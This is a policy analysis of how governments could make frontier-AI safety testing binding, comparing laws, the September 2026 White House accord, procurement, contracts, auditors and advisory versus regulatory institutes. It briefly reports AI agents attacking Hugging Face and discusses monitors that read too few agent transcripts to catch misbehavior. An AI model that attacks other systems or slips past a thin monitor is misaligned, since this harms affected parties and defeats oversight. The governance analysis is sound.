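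### Britain's promised bill

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its program, the British government promised to seek legislation placing requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. That November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a law would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length public body, outside ministers' direct control.

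This would give UK AISI a right to test models and some protection from ministers. It might have helped in September 2026, when the White House asked companies to withhold new models, although Anthropic could then have faced conflicting demands from two governments. Kyle did not describe a power to stop a release, so the institute would still be an adviser.

### The instruments compared

The table leaves out the June draft because its sponsors have moved on to the FRONTIER Act. "Own framework" means the developer writes the standard it must follow.

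| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Duty to submit a model | Access for testers | Test standard | Hold order | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Only when the Commission asks | Up to everything employees can use | Systemic risk; no fixed pass marks | Restriction or withdrawal; urgent measures possible before release | Hearing; Court of Justice |
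| China's filing rule | In force since 2023 | Before public launch | Test results and a working service | Fixed pass marks, mainly for content | No public launch without filing | General administrative law |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None | None | Own framework | None | Courts decide on penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | None | None | Own framework | None | Courts decide on penalties |
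| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Pending in the Senate | Before deployment | Code, data and weights on request | None yet | Only against developers that do not take part | No special procedure |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House | Largest developers must hire a licensed assessor | Records, staff and systems | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | For imminent catastrophic risk, before or after release | Hearing; federal court after a final order |
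| AI Kill Switch Act | Pending in the House | None announced | None announced | CISA would define the emergencies | Slowdown or shutdown in an emergency | None announced |
| UK bill | Not introduced | Promised | Promised, without details | None announced | None announced | None announced |

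## Could tests bind developers without a licensing law?

Under existing law, a government can penalize a developer that ignores a test result by refusing to buy its model, suing over a broken contract, or punishing it for misleading customers about its testing. These methods work only if the developer wants the sale, signs the contract, or makes claims about its testing. The newest American arrangement, a September 2026 accord between the White House and six companies, uses none of them.

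| Route | Who would enforce it | What a developer loses by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 accord | Nobody; a White House task force follows progress | Goodwill |
| Government purchasing | The agency that buys the model | The sale |
| Enforceable contract | A court, if the government sues | Nothing if it never signs; damages if it breaks the terms |
| Deception law | Federal and state officials, or investors | Nothing if it makes no claims; penalties or damages for false ones |
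| Industry body | The body itself, perhaps under a federal supervisor | Membership, which matters only if the law or customers require it |
| Shared insurance | The insurer | Its cover |

### The September 2026 accord

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The company now involved is SpaceX, because xAI has become part of it, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, explain. The document runs to fewer than 400 words, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four commitments:

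- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company deals with what they uncover.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published some in a statement after the companies met with its task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The Jerusalem Post quotes the statement in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

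| Deadline | Step | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team | How much authority it has |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical controls | How strict the controls must be |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place | Whether anyone outside the company must approve them |
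| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | What follows if the committee finds a breach |

Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, receive the first report a year later, and still have met every deadline.

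The auditor also assesses only whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", which depends on what the company intended. If a developer set its monitor to read 1% of its agents' transcripts, an auditor could confirm that the monitor did so and give it a clean report, even though it would miss most of the misbehavior. An institute's test, by contrast, measures what the model can do and how it behaves.

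Supporters of self-policing can point to OpenAI, which halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, according to Rugaber and colleagues. But on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported, drawing on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff's security concerns months before its agents attacked Hugging Face (cited in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Companies could also ignore the internal teams the accord relies on.

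Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the text. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon had both joined earlier White House commitments in July 2023, which promised security testing partly by independent experts, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). Microsoft had also agreed in May to testing by both institutes, so the two companies' absence is weak evidence that they oppose outside testing. But it shows that the accord can do little about a company that does not sign.

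The board committee may give the accord some indirect legal force. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors can be liable for failing to oversee a company's central safety risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which followed three deaths from contaminated Blue Bell ice cream, the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue the company's directors for having no system to oversee food safety. A committee that received an alarming audit and did nothing might give shareholders a similar case. They would have to prove bad faith, which is difficult, and any damages would go to the company, not to people the model had harmed.

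### Selling to the government

A government can set conditions on the AI models it buys without passing a new law. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality first, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Another order could require a model to test satisfactorily at the American center before an agency buys it. The agency would enforce the requirement by refusing the model or canceling the contract.

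How much a purchasing condition would achieve depends on what the sales are worth to the developer. Suppose a developer makes $100 million a year in profit from federal contracts and loses $20 million for each week a launch is delayed. It would accept a three-week delay to repair a flaw, costing $60 million, to keep a year of federal business, but it might refuse an eight-week delay, which would cost $160 million. Purchasing therefore works best for moderately expensive repairs, though it could also secure more expensive ones if banks, hospitals and other large customers adopted the same condition.

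The condition would also have to cover the public launch. If it applied only to the government's own purchases, a developer could release an untested model to everyone else and submit it for testing only when it wanted the federal contract. But courts may be wary of conditions that reach far beyond the product on sale. Several federal courts blocked a 2021 rule that required contractors' staff to be vaccinated against COVID-19, because they doubted that purchasing law allowed it. A requirement to test the model the government is buying would be easier to defend than a rule about everything the developer does.

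Officials can also abuse this power. After the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a company might reasonably suspect that a failed test was punishment for something else. Published pass marks would reduce that suspicion. Britain gave up this power over Google DeepMind in their 2025 memorandum.

### Contracts in place of memoranda

The memoranda between institutes and developers mostly record intentions, which a contract could make binding. A developer might promise to submit each frontier model 30 days before release, and to delay the release if the testers find any of a few dangers listed in the contract. In return, the institute could offer, for example, classified information about attackers or the use of a secure laboratory. The British memoranda already leave room for separate binding agreements.

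If the developer launched early, the government could sue. But it would struggle to prove damages, because a premature launch may cause the institute no financial loss. The two sides could instead agree in advance on a sum the developer would owe. American courts generally refuse to enforce such a sum if it looks like a punishment rather than a reasonable forecast of loss. English law is more flexible. Since *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), a fixed sum can be enforced unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest, and an institute could argue that public safety is one.

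The amount a developer owes for breaking its promise to wait would have to exceed what it gains by launching early. If waiting three weeks would cost $60 million, a developer would find it cheaper to pay a fixed sum of $10 million and launch. A court could also order the developer to wait, but only if the government got to court before the launch.

A contract's main advantage over a memorandum is that the developer has to decide whether to accept a delay before it knows the test result, when a delay still seems minor. The developer can refuse to sign or renew. A contract could make a cooperative company's promise more reliable, but it would not help an institute with a company that never wanted to be tested.

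### Punishing a false promise

American law can punish a company for misleading people about its tests. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may act against business practices that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. In 2012 Facebook, now Meta, settled FTC charges that it had misled users about the privacy of their data. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement. Heavy penalties usually come only after a company has violated an earlier order.

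A specific claim is much easier to enforce than a vague one. If a developer advertised that an auditor had found no serious weakness in its safeguards, when the auditor had found two, the FTC could compare the advertisement with the report. It would have far more trouble proving that a company's controls were not "robust". The pledge to hire an auditor by December 31 falls between the two, because anyone can check whether a company kept it, but a company that tried and failed may not have deceived anyone.

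The FTC may not be keen to act. Duball notes that Trump left it out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models. The Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter*, a case about Trump's dismissal of an FTC commissioner, also gave the president more control over such agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) cites it as a new constraint on their independence. But state attorneys general can bring their own cases under state law.

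Investors may become a stronger check. A company that sells shares to the public can owe damages if it hides or misstates important facts. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic has prepared a prospectus for a share sale that warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A general warning like that might not protect a company that concealed a specific, serious test result. But investors can sue only over what the company told them, so they would have no such claim if it disclosed the result and released the model anyway.

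Deception law can also encourage developers to promise less, because they can't be held liable for breaking promises they never made. State disclosure laws partly solve this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework.

### An industry body modeled on finance

The most ambitious proposal is modeled on the regulation of stockbrokers. American brokerage firms answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that they fund. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. By law, nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must belong to FINRA, so a firm that it expels loses most of its business.

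In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a similar watchdog to vet AI models, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026). In September OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported in October that Jay Clayton, the task force's chair, may let the industry set one up.

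The best argument for such a body is expertise. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier thinks the government is poorly equipped to detect the dangers of advanced models or to judge the laboratories' remedies (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). A private body could match the salaries that AI researchers earn elsewhere, which the American center can do for a few dozen people at most. It might also be harder for the White House to silence. Gadinis prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026).

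But FINRA gets its power from the law that makes firms join. An AI body without such a law could expel a developer, but the developer would keep selling its models. If Congress made membership a condition of selling a frontier model, membership would be close to a license.

Private enforcement still needs public supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body would therefore need a government supervisor like the SEC, with staff who understood frontier models well enough to overrule its decisions. That would recreate much of the government capacity that the private body was meant to replace.

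Competition law is another difficulty, because rivals that agree to delay products, or shut out a company that won't join, risk an antitrust case. Standards bodies can often avoid this through open membership and fair procedures, and federal supervision would help. Regulatory capture would still be a risk, because the members would write the standards. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but not as a substitute for public oversight. That seems the right limit, since an industry body could keep technical tests up to date while a public agency decided what happened to a model that failed.

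An insurer could give companies a financial stake in following the rules. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, that would enforce standards and review incidents. If six developers shared losses equally, a $600 million claim against one would cost each of them $100 million, so the other five would have a strong reason to insist on tests. But the careless developer would pay only a sixth of the damage it had caused, so the insurer would have to charge risky members more or refuse to cover them.

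Developers will want that cover only if they expect to pay for accidents. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, which Duball describes. If courts hold developers liable for what their agents do, ignoring a bad test result will become more expensive.

### Who chooses the auditor?

The accord does not stop a company from choosing and paying its own auditor, who may worry about losing the next contract over an awkward report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) compared this arrangement with an alternative among polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The alternative assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their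 emissions.

AI audits are harder to recheck than pollution readings, so the gain might be smaller. But the experiment supports the main idea in the Federation of American Scientists' proposal for a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign an auditor to each job. Developers could not shop for a lenient auditor, and auditors would not lose income for finding serious flaws. The proposal goes further than the rules for company accounts, under which a public board oversees auditors but each company picks its own.

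A second proposal would keep developers' money out of the assessment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess models under the June executive order. The centers do not depend on developers for funding, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work. An outside assessor could also catch mistakes by the NSA's director, who both sets and applies the order's classified threshold. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the program that authorizes cloud services for government use.

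The centers would be independent of developers but not of the government. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would designate them. Anthropic might not regard them as neutral after its dispute with the Pentagon. A better assessment would also be no more binding than the present one.

### Developers that stay outside

Neither proposal would apply to a developer that refuses to take part. The clearinghouse depends on an opt-in fee, and the research centers would work within a voluntary framework. Opting out could also spread. If six developers split fixed costs of $60 million a year, each pays $10 million. If two leave, the remaining four pay $15 million each, which gives them a stronger reason to leave too.

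Congress could make the fee compulsory without requiring anyone to pass a test. Without a new law, the best remedy is probably for federal agencies, and later banks and insurers, to accept only audits that the clearinghouse assigned. A developer that stayed outside the clearinghouse would then lose customers, and the government would not have to decide whether anyone outside the government could use the model.

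That pressure would be weakest on a foreign company that gives its model away, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Agencies could refuse to use such a model, but none of these routes would have kept Kimi K3 off the internet.

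## Should institutes stay advisory or become regulators?

An advisory institute may learn more from developers because they have less to fear from it than from a regulator, but a regulator can do more with what it learns. Several recent proposals seek both advantages by giving an institute a legal right to test models while another body decides whether those models go on sale. The evidence favors that split over turning an institute into a regulator, though much of the evidence is weak.

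### Who wants what

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026), Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US institute, says its founders put their testers in the wrong place, because the teams needed to work inside the AI companies but had neither the money nor the access. He wants Congress to fund such teams and wants federal agencies to buy systems with published test evidence, but he does not ask for a power to block releases. UK AISI wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on November 29, 2026 that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, though it called this highly uncertain. Burnham read two passages from the letter to MPs the next day, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), and neither passage asks for new powers.

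Developers disagree about how much power a testing body should have. OpenAI published a federal blueprint in June 2026 that would require the American center to evaluate models before release. Khan (2026) explains in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary named after the blueprint, that the center could not block a model and that the developer could launch anyway if the center missed a deadline. Eight days after the blueprint, Anthropic proposed an agency that could block or deter dangerous releases, though it said policymakers could start with something lighter. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body that developers would fund and that would test models they volunteer. Taylor objects that this puts the measurement inside the institutions being measured.

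*Safety first?* (May 2024), from the London research group the Ada Lovelace Institute, called for UK AISI and sector regulators to have the power to block releases. By July 2026 the group instead wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The campaign group ControlAI wants to turn UK AISI itself into the regulator.

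British legislators have moved toward regulation faster than ministers. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, including the lack of power to restrict or halt deployment. Parliament's human rights committee had called in September for a new oversight body with "teeth" (Woollacott, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has said the government will consider regulation if voluntary safeguards fall short, according to the law firm TLT (2026). In a September letter, Narayan (2026) told the business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that he was still considering the full range of interventions.

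### The case for staying advisory

If an institute gained regulatory powers, developers could become less candid with it. The FAA ran into this problem in 1975 when it set up a program for pilots to report near misses and their own mistakes. Many pilots did not trust an agency that could suspend their licenses, so from 1976 NASA collected the reports and removed the names. AI developers have also been open with bodies that cannot punish them. In 2025 Anthropic gave the institutes a list of known weaknesses, and OpenAI's staff met with UK AISI staff about once a week.

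Supporters of regulation can reply that a law would replace goodwill with a duty to disclose. How well that duty worked would depend on the penalty for staying silent. Suppose outside testers could help a developer fix a weakness it knows about, saving it $5 million, but a three-week hold would cost it $60 million. The developer would gain by telling an advisory institute, which cannot impose a hold. Without a penalty for silence, it would tell a regulator only if it thought the chance of a hold was below about 8% (5 ÷ 60).

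If the chance of a hold were 50%, telling the regulator about the weakness would cost the developer $25 million on average (0.5 × 60 − 5), so the expected penalty for hiding it would have to be higher than that. If the regulator caught one concealment in ten, the fine would need to exceed $250 million. If inspections let it catch half, just over $50 million would be enough. A regulator therefore needs inspectors as well as large fines. Even then, a company can hand over thousands of pages without pointing out the one that worries its engineers.

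Keeping an institute advisory does not guarantee that developers will be open with it either. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given UK AISI the early access it had asked for, although at least two had kept their commitments by June. UK AISI had no power to penalize developers that withheld access.

A second argument for staying advisory is that good scientists prefer research to enforcement. The OECD noted in 2024 that the British institute had hired top researchers from large AI companies and then opened an office in San Francisco to be near more. Pay probably doesn't explain the hires, since Meta reportedly offered one researcher €190 million, more than the annual budget of UK AISI, the American center or the EU's AI Office, according to LawAI (2026).

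But recruitment is the weakest part of the case for staying advisory. The AI Office is a regulator, and nobody has shown that it recruits worse than an advisory body with the same money. The FAA employs test pilots and the FDA employs medical reviewers, so enforcement powers do not drive all experts away. Some AI researchers may prefer a body with enforcement powers. TLT reported in August 2026 that more than 1,200 senior staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed a letter asking the government to slow AI development.

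Speed is a better argument for keeping institutes advisory. UK AISI reported results from three cyber ranges between April and December 2026 and did not have to consult anyone before making the tests harder. Khan points out that an American agency would have to go through formal rulemaking to make any change to binding requirements. Definitions can take even longer. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

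Khan also says the same procedures have benefits. Public consultation makes it harder for the best-informed company to shape the rules in private, and stable rules let developers plan. A law could also set the required result, such as how long safeguards must withstand an untrained attacker, and let testers change their methods. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a related debate over whether to create a regulator soon or wait for the science to mature, perhaps giving ministers powers in the meantime.

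Advisers also hope to keep their credibility by staying out of enforcement. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* (Granados Hernández) argues that governments will need an independent appraisal in the next AI crisis and that London is the best place to get one. Foreign governments might well trust a laboratory more if it had no power over the companies it was judging.

Advisory institutes depend on the companies whose models they test. Araujo and colleagues cite critics who think the institutes' close relations with industry have been productive but could affect their impartiality. Many evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute that current testing practices suit companies better than they suit the public or regulators. Taylor thinks publishing methods and making measurements reproducible keeps testing independent, but a regulator could do both. The American center had no enforcement powers,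 yet its credibility still suffered when officials stopped it from publishing.

### The case for regulatory power

An institute that relies on a company's consent has a reason to be careful about what it publishes. Ritchie observes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that developers currently get a useful free service from UK AISI, and that its evaluation of Mythos emphasized new capabilities as much as risks. Private evaluators have a similar problem. On November 30 Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

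There is little sign so far that companies punish UK AISI for bad news. After its unfavorable reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, it still tested newer models from both companies. Anthropic did withhold Mythos 5.1, but probably at the White House's request. Self-censorship by the institute would be harder to detect, since a softened report looks much like an honest report on a safer model.

A legal right of access would remove most of the worry about losing access without giving the institute a veto. That worry is therefore a good argument for compulsory testing but a weak one for letting the institute block a release.

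OpenAI and Anthropic have repaired flaws after private warnings, so the Ada Lovelace Institute went too far in 2024 when it called testing "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute". But UK AISI's findings on Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra had no known effect on either release. Ritchie considers UK AISI excellent at warning of danger, but thinks a way to stop it is still needed.

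Advice can still reach the top of a government. The day after UK AISI's letter, Burnham announced four principles:

- People must stay in control of AI at every level.
- Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies.
- Governments should aim for the benefits of AI while reducing its dangers.

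The letter was only one influence, and another prime minister might not have acted on it. Burnham also mentioned talks with developers and other leaders, and said that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported in November than in the previous six months combined. He called the principles the start of a conversation, so no developer has to change anything yet.

The last argument for giving institutes legal powers is that voluntary cooperation may fail as models become more dangerous. Ritchie points out that a warning from UK AISI could expose a developer to a negligence claim, because the company could no longer say it did not know about the danger. A developer would therefore have less reason to invite testers if it suspected they would find something dangerous.

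Higher stakes can also make a developer more careful, since a worse accident would do it more damage. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger. But Burnham told MPs that people in the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, had said intervention was needed. This suggests that at least some developers doubt they can hold back while their competitors go ahead.

### If politics captures the regulator

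Regulatory powers would make an institute more useful to people who want to misuse it. Anyone who captures an advisory institute can bury a finding or publish a misleading one. If the institute were a regulator, they could also block a company that has offended the president, or give official approval to a favored company's dangerous model. The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows how quickly a government can use such a power without a published standard. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British security think tank RUSI, suggests that the order may be only the beginning of treating AI development as a national security matter.

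The risk of capture can outweigh the benefit of making an institute a regulator, even if capture is fairly rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that an honest regulator would prevent $1 billion more harm each year than an adviser, while a captured one would lead to $3 billion more harm than an adviser. The regulator is then the better choice only if the chance of capture is less than one in four. People who disagree about regulation often disagree about how likely capture is, how much harm an honest regulator would prevent, and how much a captured one would cause.

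Keeping the institute advisory does not remove the danger, however. In June the American center had no power to stop a release, but the Commerce Department stopped one anyway. A statute could restrain officials more than the present arrangement does. Anthropic suggests requiring the agency to hold all models of similar capability to the same standard and forbidding it to favor or penalize a developer for unrelated reasons. A court could enforce such a rule, but it would help less if the president used export controls again, so Congress would have to limit those too.

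### Three designs in between

OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* is the clearest example of a proposal for compulsory testing without a veto. OpenAI argues that the federal government should lead the testing because no state can fully match its expertise, resources and access. Under this design, institutes would not have to fear losing access to models, and developers could speak fairly openly because a bad result could not stop a launch.

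Its force would depend on the center's capacity, as Khan notes. If the center could finish 10 evaluations a quarter and developers submitted 16 models, six could lawfully go on sale before their tests were complete. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on frontier safety. Khan warns that if Congress overrode the state laws before the center had working methods, neither system would protect anyone.

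A second design keeps the institute advisory and creates a separate regulator that must respond to the institute's findings. The split mainly avoids a conflict of interest, since an institute that had approved a model would have a reason to defend that decision if something went wrong. If the regulator had approved the model, the institute could investigate without judging itself. US aviation has a similar split. The FAA certifies aircraft and a separate agency, the NTSB, investigates accidents, which can include judging the FAA's work, as it did after the 2024 Boeing accident.

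The drawback of separating testing from regulation is that the regulator must either trust a report on tests it did not run or repeat some of the work, and it needs scientists who can judge which to do. In the Heron example, the testers confirmed the flaw on day 19 of a review that had to end by day 32. A separate regulator that needed ten days to check their evidence would have decided on day 29. If the testers had confirmed the flaw four days later, the regulator would have missed the deadline.

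Running both an institute and a regulator would also cost more than running one body. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimates that established safety regulators typically cost over £100 million a year to run well, which is more than UK AISI's budget. It suggests charging industry fees to help cover the cost. Hiring may be a harder problem, because few people understand frontier models and a regulator could recruit them from the institute.

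Ritchie would protect developers' candor by strictly limiting what the institute may tell the regulator. He says that UK AISI already keeps confidential information from Britain's competition and communications regulators, and that finance solved a similar problem decades ago. But a complete barrier would prevent the regulator from acting on the institute's findings. A published list could specify which findings the institute must pass on, such as a confirmed way for untrained users to get help with a pathogen. Developers could then discuss lesser weaknesses freely and would know in advance which weaknesses might lead to a hold.

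The third design would let the institute impose one short pause, say 14 days, and leave any longer hold to a regulator or court. This would reduce the handover problem, because the model would stay off the market while the regulator or court studied the evidence. At $20 million a week, a mistaken pause would cost the developer $40 million. The single test described earlier wrongly flagged 9.5 acceptable models in every 100, so mistaken pauses would cost developers $380 million per 100 models, compared with $570 million for three-week holds.

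A short pause would do less to preserve candor. The developer that stood to save $5 million by reporting a weakness would volunteer it only if the chance of a pause were below 12.5%, instead of about 8%, so a possible pause would still be a strong reason to stay quiet. The pause would also achieve little unless someone else had to make a decision before it ended. Otherwise, the developer could launch the same flawed model on day 15.

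| Design | What it would improve | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing, no veto | Developers could not withdraw access | A developer ignores the result, or the deadline passes first |
| Separate regulator that must answer findings | Someone with power must consider each serious finding | The handover takes too long, or the regulator lacks experts |
| Short pause by the institute | A dangerous model waits while others decide | Developers hide weaknesses, or nobody decides in time |

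The second design is the best of the three for a country that can afford it, provided the institute also has the right of access included in the first design. The regulator, not the institute, should hold any power to pause a release, so that testers can still truthfully tell developers that the institute cannot punish them. A smaller country might have to put testing and regulation in one body with separate staff, and accept that developers will be somewhat less candid.

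### What would change the argument?

Unlike UK AISI, the EU's AI Office can get a developer fined. Early evidence from the two slightly favors keeping institutes advisory. UK AISI had tested Mythos Preview by April 2026, while Anthropic did not agree to give the European Commission access to Mythos until June. OpenAI also showed its agents' transcripts to METR, which has no legal powers, whereas the AI Office judged the documents submitted to it voluntarily to be insufficient.

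The differences in both comparisons have other possible explanations. Anthropic had worked with UK AISI for longer, and METR and the AI Office may have asked OpenAI different questions. The Commission also had no power to fine anyone until August. A fairer test would therefore follow models released since then and record when each body got access and how much it could see. The table lists other observations that would help.

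| Observation | Would favor an advisory institute | Would favor regulatory powers |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the same new model | UK AISI gets it earlier or sees more | The AI Office sees as much or more |
| Weaknesses developers report without being asked | Fewer reports after a body gains powers | No fall in reports |
| Access after a critical report | Continues as before | Shrinks or ends |
| Findings that are expensive to fix | Developers delay launches on advice alone | Developers launch anyway |
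| Recruitment after a body gains powers | Scientists leave or turn down jobs | The body hires as well as before |
| Treatment of similar models | Regulators favor companies with political friends | Regulators apply the same standard to all |

Outsiders can already see some of this, such as whether UK AISI keeps its access after a critical report, but not how many weaknesses developers mention privately. UK AISI and the AI Office could each publish that number once a year without naming the companies or describing the flaws.
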